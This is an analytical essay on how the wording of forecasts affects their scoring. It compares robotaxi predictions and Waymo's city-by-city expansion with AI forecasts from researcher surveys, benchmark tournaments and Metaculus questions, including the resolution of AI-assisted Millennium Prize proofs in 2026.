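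A reader in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion, accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. But a disengagement means that the automated system stopped driving, so the figure does not show how often a car asked for advice and then continued by itself. Brooks says that the companies do not publish that rate, and that people believe the requests come every few miles.

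In mid-2026 he relaxed the rule for one forecast, the number of cities with driverless taxis. He now counts cities where the taxis have remote assistance, but not those where they have a safety driver, and he still says the total will not reach 50 before 2028. He assumed that Waymo would end 2026 with ten cities and would have to grow fivefold in one year. It had 14 by September 2026, so it would need 36 more in 16 months. His forecast will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

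If he applied the relaxed rule to every forecast, he would still be right about ten cities, because Waymo served only three at the start of 2025. The fixed-stop forecast would depend on whether a suburb like Chandler counts as a major city, and the 2032 forecast would be wrong. If "no earlier than 2032" meant a 5% chance of such a service by January 2025, its Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.0025 if Waymo does not count and 0.90 if it does, and whether Waymo counts depends on a condition he had not written down.

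He could have written it as a number, such as at most one request for help per 100 miles. One of his newer forecasts, for the ten years to 2036, comes close. It makes the rate of human intervention the key measure of whether driverless cars succeed, since that rate will determine whether they are profitable.

### The Carmack–Atwood bet

Another forecast combines a level with a place. In March 2022 the game programmer John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, cars that meet "SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available for passenger use in major cities. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood defines a major city as any of the ten most populous in the United States.

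The two halves of the bet are in tension, because a Level 5 car is not limited to particular cities, while a car that can drive only in Phoenix is Level 4. If on the deadline anyone can pay for a driverless ride within a boundary in Phoenix, and remote staff occasionally advise the cars, the winner will depend on how the parties read the terms.

| Reading | Winner |
|---|---|
| Any paid driverless service in a top-ten city is enough | Carmack |
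| The car must handle all ordinary conditions, but only within the city | Carmack if the service covers the whole city in all ordinary weather; otherwise Atwood |
| The car must be Level 5, and people must be able to ride in it in a top-ten city | Atwood if the boundary reflects a technical limit; Carmack if it is only a business decision |
| As above, and no person may help the car from a distance | Atwood |

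They are very unlikely to have meant the first reading. When they made the bet, Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in the Phoenix suburbs, so under that reading Carmack would have won if the service had moved only a few miles.

On the second reading, the choice of city matters a great deal. Carmack needs only one of the ten cities, so he would choose Phoenix, where it hardly ever snows, over Chicago, and the bet would be about the easiest large city in the country for driverless cars.

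The third reading fits the text best. The terms require the car to be Level 5, and "in major cities" describes where passengers can get one. If Waymo served all ten cities by 2030 but its cars could not drive elsewhere, Carmack would still lose. If Waymo said that its cars could drive elsewhere and that it had chosen not to expand, the parties would have to judge whether this was true, because J3016 allows a Level 5 system to have a boundary for business reasons.

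It is also unclear whether remote help is allowed. Atwood writes that the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction", which could refer to the passenger alone or to everyone, including staff in a control room.

Atwood's description of Level 5 also differs from the standard he cites. He requires the car to drive "under all conditions" except natural disasters and emergencies. J3016 lets a Level 5 car pull over and wait when there is glare ice, which is dangerous but ordinary in winter in many places.

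The bet's outcome would tell us little about taxis in American cities, because Atwood could win even if most Americans in large cities can hail a driverless car by then. The Manifold market on Level 5 would not be a good guide to the bet, since its creator also requires sales to consumers on two continents.

### The wording or the forecaster

Forecasts by place may seem to have done well, and forecasts of full autonomy badly, because of who made them rather than how they were worded. Brooks is a sceptic who wrote about places, while most of the executives were optimists with products to sell who wrote about full autonomy. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the forecaster also requires company forecasts about places and outsiders' forecasts about full autonomy, and there are a few of each.

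| | Full autonomy | Named cities |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 due, none met | nuTonomy and Tesla missed; Waymo succeeded |
| Outsiders | Metaculus gave 35% to an event that did not happen | Brooks mostly right, with one disputed forecast |

The start-up nuTonomy said in 2016 that it would run commercial self-driving taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities worldwide by 2020. Driverless Future lists this promise alongside vaguer ones. Like those, it failed, at least if "self-driving" means that nobody on board is ready to take over. Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. It promised to open in five more cities in 2026 and had done so by about March.

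Waymo and nuTonomy worded their forecasts the same way, with opposite results, while outsiders were reasonably accurate whether they named a place or made a general claim. In these few cases, accuracy depended more on who made the forecast than on which wording they used. It also depended on how far ahead they were looking. Waymo made promises for the following year and already had a working service to copy, whereas nuTonomy was forecasting two to four years ahead from a trial that had just begun.

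One forecaster, Chris Urmson, did use both forms. He led Google's driverless-car project before founding Aurora, which develops driving systems. In 2019 he expected small-scale services within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. He was right about the small-scale services but too optimistic about the number of vehicles. A reader of Brooks's blog quoted Urmson as expecting tens of thousands within five years, while an estimate for August 2025 put Waymo's fleet at about 1,800.

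The reader and Brooks disagreed about what Urmson had forecast. The reader thought Urmson expected a large Level 4 fleet soon. Brooks insisted that "30 to 50 years" referred to Level 5, and used it to argue that artificial general intelligence must be even further away. In the quotations they exchanged, Urmson mentioned no level. He was describing how coverage would grow, and converting this into an arrival date for a single level leaves out the early part of his forecast, which was the part that came true.

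This comparison is not a fair experiment. Brooks grades his own forecasts, and he has an interest in the subject because he contrasts Waymo's remote crews with his current company's robots, which work without them. The forecasts also differ in difficulty, and almost none include a probability. The record supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders can usually settle questions about who can ride, where, and who else is on board, but often cannot settle questions about levels.

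### Forecasts still open

Newer forecasts are more likely to specify a service area or a share of the population. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility forecast that until at least 2033 driverless technology would appear mainly as robotaxi fleets inside digital boundaries and as hands-off systems in private cars that still need an engaged driver. S&P's customers include carmakers, who had a commercial reason to want a cautious forecast after a decade of missed dates. So far events fit the robotaxi part of the forecast well, but that part includes no number of cities or vehicles to grade it against.

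Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024. The final forecast was 1%, and Metaculus resolved the question as "no" almost nine months after the deadline. A new version of the question, with a deadline in May 2029, stood at 85% in a copy from about September 2025. By then Amazon's Zoox had opened a robotaxi service to the public in Las Vegas, but its rides were free, so people could still dispute whether it was "commercially available".

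Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access* (2024) combines the two forms in a question about when those shares of Americans will have access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving. The level excludes cars that need a supervising driver, and the percentages measure how far the service has spread. A forecaster who expects the service to start quickly but expand slowly can put the three dates far apart, which a single date for Level 4 would not allow. Access is still broader than use, because a resident who can hail a driverless car only within a few miles of home may make most trips some other way.

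Another question on the site is whether Tesla will be the first company with a million Level 4 vehicles able to use over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States by 2037. The forecast stood at 66%. The question specifies a level, a fleet size and an operating domain, so it would be much harder to satisfy with a small service than "Level 4 by 2037". But the 90% refers to roads, not trips, so a fleet could miss the target because it can't use thousands of miles of remote rural road, and still be able to make nearly every trip that people want.

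## Forecasts of AI by task and by general milestone

Forecasts about driverless cars differ in both their wording and who made them, so the record doesn't separate the effects of the two. Surveys of AI researchers come closer to a controlled experiment because their designers randomly assigned different wordings to respondents.

### All tasks or all occupations

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described the first of these surveys in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth responded. Most respondents estimated when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random subset instead estimated when "full automation of labor" would become possible, meaning machines could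 do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and noted the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group where Grace works, repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results of all three surveys:

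| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by | Gap | Respondents (tasks, occupations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

The gap runs in the wrong direction. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier:

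P(all occupations by year y) ≥ P(all tasks by year y)

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two questions differed in more than their key phrases. The occupation question came after questions about four specific jobs and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or counted the time employers would take to adopt the machines, despite instructions in both questions to ignore adoption.

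As a group, respondents in 2016 expected machines to do every task within 45 years, but they expected automating the single job of AI researcher to take longer: 80 years among those from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. The number of occupations therefore can't be the whole explanation, and thinking about a particular job seems to matter too.

A second random split changed only how respondents expressed their uncertainty. Half received probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Better resolution criteria could not remove this difference, because both groups read the same definition of the event.

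The surveys show that people can picture the same future very differently when asked about a general milestone. They do not compare a level with an operating domain, because both definitions cover everything people do at work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey with a tighter definition, under which machines had to outperform the median worker at more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. This definition supplies the task list and pass mark that "Levels of AGI" does not specify, although applying it would still require testing thousands of tasks.

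### The dates for single tasks

The same surveys included narrow milestones, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Their forecast dates were much steadier than those for the general milestones. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for a narrow task moved one year earlier, while the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The general milestones' dates were more distant, so they had more room to move.

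Steady forecasts were not necessarily accurate. These four from 2016 went wrong in both directions:

| Task | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | In 2023 Grace and colleagues still described it as needing substantial progress in robotics |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Language models wrote competent short essays by 2023 |
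| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Almost certainly possible by 2026 |
| Routinely and autonomously produce theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Partly achieved by 2026 |

The respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well as shop staff about 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam entrants. In fact, the two milestones were at most a few years apart, and AI may have reached the Putnam one first. Brooks also misjudged the order in which taxi services would arrive.

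By 2023 researchers had brought their forecast for publishable theorems forward to 2045, which was still far too late for much of what the milestone describes. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got six or seven of ten research problems basically right in June 2026. The test supplied the problems, whereas the survey's milestone also requires AI to think of the theorems. On a strict reading, AI had therefore not fully reached the milestone, but it was clearly less than two decades away.

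The 2023 respondents put the hardest mathematical task, solving a famous open problem without human help, at 2050, three years after the date for machines doing every task better than people. It is odd to expect AI to surpass people at all mathematical work and then need three more years to solve one of these problems, though the two dates are not strictly incompatible, since human mathematicians hadn't solved them either.

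### Tournaments with scores

Benchmark scores test forecasts more cleanly than the survey milestones, which are vague enough to argue about. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark.

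Forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, but the best score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. On a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand attempts to fool them, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

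The MATH forecasts resolved on 30 June 2022, the same day Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%. If they had resolved a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, even though their understanding of AI would have been the same.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Minerva reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. The Hypermind interface had limited how much uncertainty some forecasters could express, but Samotsvety had no such limit and still expected much slower progress.

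Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, and Hypermind last. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his forecast. The benchmark and the type of question had not changed, so the improvement came from better forecasters, better information or luck. He had only two results to judge from.

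Even here, the score depended on the rules. A method from the research that produced the 69.6% would have added about ten points, but it used training data that the question did not allow. Soon after the deadline, a GPT-4 system that could run code reached 84.3%. In the comments on Steinhardt's article, readers disagreed about whether such scores should count. One said the no-calculator rule was essential, since a program can try every possible answer to some problems. Another could not find that rule in the Metaculus question.

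A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, had 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

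| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasts were least accurate on the Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had a Brier score of 0.84 on this question and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The question specified the contest, the standard and the date, and almost nobody could dispute the answer.

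The participants underestimated progress in AI, but not because they were cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

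Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so forecasting MATH accurately did not make someone more likely to be right about the distant future. The participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a general milestone that has yet to resolve. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge makes the question scorable, but forecasters then have to predict his opinion as well as the technology.

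### When narrow forecasts were close

Not every group underestimated AI. The website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about the end of 2025, roughly a year ahead. Most were fairly new to AI work and expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Forecast | Result |
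|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters had an advantage over Steinhardt's because AI was already improving quickly on the tests. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% at about the time of the survey. They also had a deadline only a year away. Those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so opinions about the general milestone were again a poor guide to skill on narrow questions.

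The closest forecast in the table was for the score on FrontierMath, a flawed test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the test's problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The forecasters had correctly predicted the published score, which is slightly different from predicting how well AI can do mathematics.

Their forecasts of AI use were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies deal with one city and regulator after another. That is a good reason to be cautious about robotaxis. Software subscriptions face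 fewer such barriers, and in 2025 they spread faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

### Milestones made of several conditions

The AI Digest survey also included forecasts of levels. OpenAI rated the danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and forecasters estimated the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

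The weapons forecast failed because a model had to meet only one of two conditions to reach "high". It could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give substantial help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that new threats were unlikely, and Epoch AI's analyst agrees that none appeared, but AI met the second condition.

Metaculus's best-known question about AGI joins its conditions with "and". Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when someone would announce a single system that could pass four tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them:

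- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that it is the human.
- Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires everyday knowledge.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

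The milestone arrives only when AI passes the last test, so its date is the latest of the four:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose that the chances of passing the four tests by a certain date are 70% for the Turing test, 99% for the mathematics test, and 99% and 90% for the other two. The chance of passing all four is at most 70%, and it is 62% if the tests are independent. Making the mathematics test certain would raise that 62% by less than one point, while making the Turing test certain would raise it to 88%. An AI's progress from school mathematics to the hardest open problems would therefore barely affect the forecast.

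The actual date may be later still, because the terms require "a single unified software system" (quoted in Our World in Data, 2023), so four specialised programs that each passed one test would not count. The date also depends on whether somebody runs the tests and announces the result, and a company has little commercial reason to spend 100 hours on an old video game.

Forecasters disagree about which test AI will pass last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it will be the Turing test, because it is the only one in which people try to expose the machine. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader instead cites *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system as reasons for betting against the milestone. Two people could therefore forecast the same date for very different reasons, which the date alone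 would not show.

When a user opened that Manifold market, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. It had moved to 2 May 2027 by July 2025 and to 17 October 2027 by late October. In the meantime, AI had reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. A reader who saw only the later date might have concluded that AI progress had slowed. Giving four separate dates would have prevented this misreading and required only a little more work from the forecasters.

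In late 2025, Metaculus' median forecast for "general AI", as opposed to "weakly general AI", was June 2033. "The Metaculus date for AGI" could therefore refer to either of two dates more than five years apart.

### A panel asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in industry. Because the panel is fixed, a change in its results is more likely to reflect people changing their minds than a change in the AI Impacts surveys is. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returns to a question from the first survey.

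LEAP also shows a problem with named levels of progress, which can combine achievements that may not arrive together. It gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The rapid scenario included many achievements, such as writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compressing years of research into days or weeks. If AI sped up research that much but could not write such novels, the outcome would match none of the three scenarios exactly.

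To make the question scorable, the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. This gave the question a clear resolution rule, but the answers were forecasts of panellists' future opinions. The institute misread them and reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different quantities, since a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

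### Five forecasts of one mathematical breakthrough

AI's mathematical results in 2026 let us compare several wordings for almost the same event. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize, and six were still open at the start of the year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed that it was valid using several checkers.

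According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Whether a forecast came true can therefore depend on how much human help it allowed.

Forecasters have given odds on AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, under terms that vary by question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included a question about AI either solving a problem or substantially assisting with one. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, on Manifold, did not mention assistance. On Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* whether AI would be responsible for the next solution, whenever it came. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has the strictest terms.

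| Forecast | What has to happen | Forecast value | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves a problem or "substantially" assists | 60% by 2040 | Yes |
| Manifold, July 2025 | AI solves a problem | 31% before 2030 | Yes on an ordinary reading, though a strict judge could object to human guidance |
| isinlor's question, late 2025 | AI solves the next problem to fall | 38% | Depends on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came first |
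| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI solves such a problem "without more input from humans" | 50% by 2050 | The Riemann proof does not qualify; Navier–Stokes might |
| Metaculus, 2024 question | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 | Not yet |

Some of the differences between these dates are reasonable. AI should be able to assist with a breakthrough before it can make one independently, and publishing in a journal takes time. The forecasters also differed, since LEAP asked 277 experts, while only 17 people had answered the strict Metaculus question. Even so, none of these groups seems to have expected the breakthrough as soon as 2026.

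LEAP's clear wording helped with scoring. Under its terms, Alpöge's own account of his work with Claude is enough to resolve the question, without anyone having to decide whether Claude is an "innovator" or an "Expert AGI". The wording also let forecasters disagree about the same event and find out who was closer. It did not help them predict when the event would happen, because that required knowing how quickly AI was learning mathematics.

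A forecast can also score well despite a large error in timing. LEAP's median of 60% by 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster had given 10% by 2027, 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The average score across the three deadlines would be 0.49, which shows much more clearly that the forecaster expected the breakthrough too late. A question about timing therefore needs several deadlines, including early ones by which the event seems unlikely.

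Very strict terms can delay a question's resolution. Alpöge released code instead of a conventional paper, and no referee could read 17 million lines. If journals take years to decide how to handle such proofs, the strict Metaculus question could stay open long after mathematicians have accepted the result and begun to use it.

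## How robotaxi services widened

Waymo started a commercial ride service in the Phoenix area in 2018, with a small fleet of minivans. By late October 2026 it operated in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Expands Into South Bay* (2026). The cars were Level 4 throughout, even with a safety driver at the wheel, so all of the growth was in the operating domain.

### From one suburb to 15 cities

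*Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, gives dates for most of the openings up to mid-2025. Most of the later dates in the table come from Waymo's announcements.

| Date | Change | Cities with public riders |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Commercial service begins in the Phoenix area | 1 |
| October 2020 | The public can ride without a driver in part of the Phoenix suburbs | 1 |
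| March 2024 | Los Angeles admits riders from a waiting list | 3, with San Francisco |
| June and November 2024 | San Francisco, then Los Angeles, open to everyone | 3 |
| March and June 2025 | Austin and Atlanta open through Uber's app | 5 |
| November 2025 | Public riders can use freeways | 5 |
| January 2026 | Miami admits its first riders | 6 |
| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando admit theirs | 10 |
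| April 2026 | Nashville admits its first riders; Waymo stops driving where fast roads may flood | 11 |
| May 2026 | Freeway rides stop everywhere | 11 |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides return for some riders in Phoenix | 11 |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa admit their first riders | 14 |
| October 2026 | San Antonio's airport opens; service areas grow in five markets | 15 |

The number of cities rose from three at the end of 2024 to five at the end of 2025, then tripled over the next ten months. Over the whole period, it doubled about every nine or ten months.

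The service area within each city grew too. Waymo's first driverless zone, in Chandler and neighbouring suburbs, covered about 50 square miles in 2020. By mid-2024 its Phoenix service area was about 315 square miles, growth of roughly 64% a year. The expansion of late October 2026 added five times the area of the original zone in about a week. According to Lambert, Los Angeles gained the coast down to Torrance, San Diego gained La Jolla, and coverage nearly doubled on the east side of Orlando.

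Ride numbers followed a different course. Young and colleagues collected the figures up to April 2025, and the later ones are Waymo's.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Cities with public riders |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6, then 10 |
| October 2026 | Over 500,000 | 15 |

Between May and October 2024, Waymo's rides tripled without any new cities. Between February and October 2026, the number of cities more than doubled, but rides grew by about a quarter. Waymo publishes round minimum figures, so the true growth may be somewhat faster. Even so, a forecaster who measured growth by the number of cities would have been wrong in both periods.

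The number of cars probably explains much of the slowdown. Waymo has to report the size of its fleet when it files a recall with NHTSA, the road safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles as of November 2025, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 as of May 2026. Waymo gave about 133 rides a week per car in February 2026 and about 129 in May, if a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) was right that the company was giving about 500,000 rides a week in May. Rides per car hardly changed, so total rides grew about as fast as the fleet, and expanding to new cities mostly spread the same cars over more places.

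One of Waymo's chief executives said in October 2025 to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. To meet that target, the company would have to double its rides in about two months, although the previous doubling took more than a year. Waymo has kept most of its promises about opening cities, so its forecasts can be reliable about where it will operate but too optimistic about how many rides it will provide.

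Robotaxi use is still tiny next to total demand. Young and colleagues estimate that Americans take about 20 million Uber and Lyft rides and make 1.1 billion vehicle trips a day. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week equal 0.4% of those Uber and Lyft rides and less than 0.01% of all vehicle trips. Coverage is certainly higher, because far more people could hail a Waymo than do.

### Freeways, airports and weather

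Area grew in so many small additions that the total looks almost smooth. Freeways opened in one large step and then closed again.

California's regulators had approved freeways as part of Waymo's ODD by March 2025. Waymo opened freeway routes to the public that November in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and later in Miami. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone at all.

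Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all four markets but continued its service on ordinary streets (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*). Waymo released new software in June. Some freeway driving resumed on 25 June, but public riders could not take freeway trips until 29 July, and then only in Phoenix and only if Waymo had approved them from a list (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). For those two months, California's written ODD still included freeways. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether "can drive on freeways" means that the designers intended it, that the state allowed it or that a passenger could book it.

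Weather limits can change even faster. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected flooding on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It did this by changing the cars' maps and adding weather controls. In May it paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of floods.

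Airport service depends partly on the airport's owner. In San Antonio, Waymo began serving the airport on the day it opened to everyone in the city. It was still testing at airports in Dallas and Nashville that summer. In late October it still offered no rides to or from Los Angeles International, although it had carried the public elsewhere in Los Angeles for two and a half years.

Hours hardly changed, since Waymo has generally run day and night. In July 2026 Waymo described its whole network as available at all times.

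Waymo removes the driver separately in each city, and sometimes for each type of vehicle. In July 2026, when it was already running without drivers in 11 cities, it began testing its driving system in a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Those cars would not count as driverless until they ran without the specialist.

Waymo's safety figures suggest that reliability did not fall as the domain grew. Through March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, and the company calculates that they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas. In Atlanta, newly added to the analysis, Waymo had no such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. This is weak evidence on its own, because a system no safer than human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time. The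 reductions in airbag and injury crashes there are better evidence because both were statistically significant. However, the analysis covers only five areas and ends before the floods and freeway closures of spring 2026.

### Whether each new city took less time

In most cities Waymo now follows roughly the same steps. It maps the streets, tests with a specialist at the wheel, removes the specialist, and then carries employees, invited riders and finally everyone. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) described removing the driver in a new city as once a feat that had "become routine".

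The clearest measure of speed is the time between the first public riders and opening to everyone.

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | About 8 months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | About 6 months |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About 8 months |
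| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |

The newest cities were much faster, but the trend isn't smooth. San Antonio took as long as Los Angeles had, perhaps because of the floods. Waymo admitted its first riders in Denver on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026), but Denver was not among the cities that opened to everyone on 14 October.

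The earlier stages also became shorter. *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (Wessling, 2025) reported that Waymo removed its drivers in Miami on 18 November 2025 and at first carried only employees. It began carrying the public in January. In San Diego and Tampa, the step from employees to public riders took less than two months.

This list includes only cities that opened, so it makes the expansion look faster than it was. In November 2025 Waymo announced that it would start in Tampa, Minneapolis and New Orleans within days, using cars with human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025)). Ten months later, only Tampa had public riders. A forecaster who used Waymo's past speed to give all three cities the same date would have been right about one of them. Snow might explain the delay in Minneapolis, but not the one in New Orleans.

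### Technology, regulation and money

The main constraint on expansion varied by place, and in California it was often permission. Waymo needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driving, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. The DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025, and the commission approved rides there on 14 August 2026 (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026). Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, called this the final approval for San Diego. The first public riders there got in less than three weeks later, so the cars had evidently been almost ready.

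Sacramento received the same approval on the same day, yet it was not among the 14 cities in September. Waymo needed permission in California, but it also had to prepare each city and send cars there.

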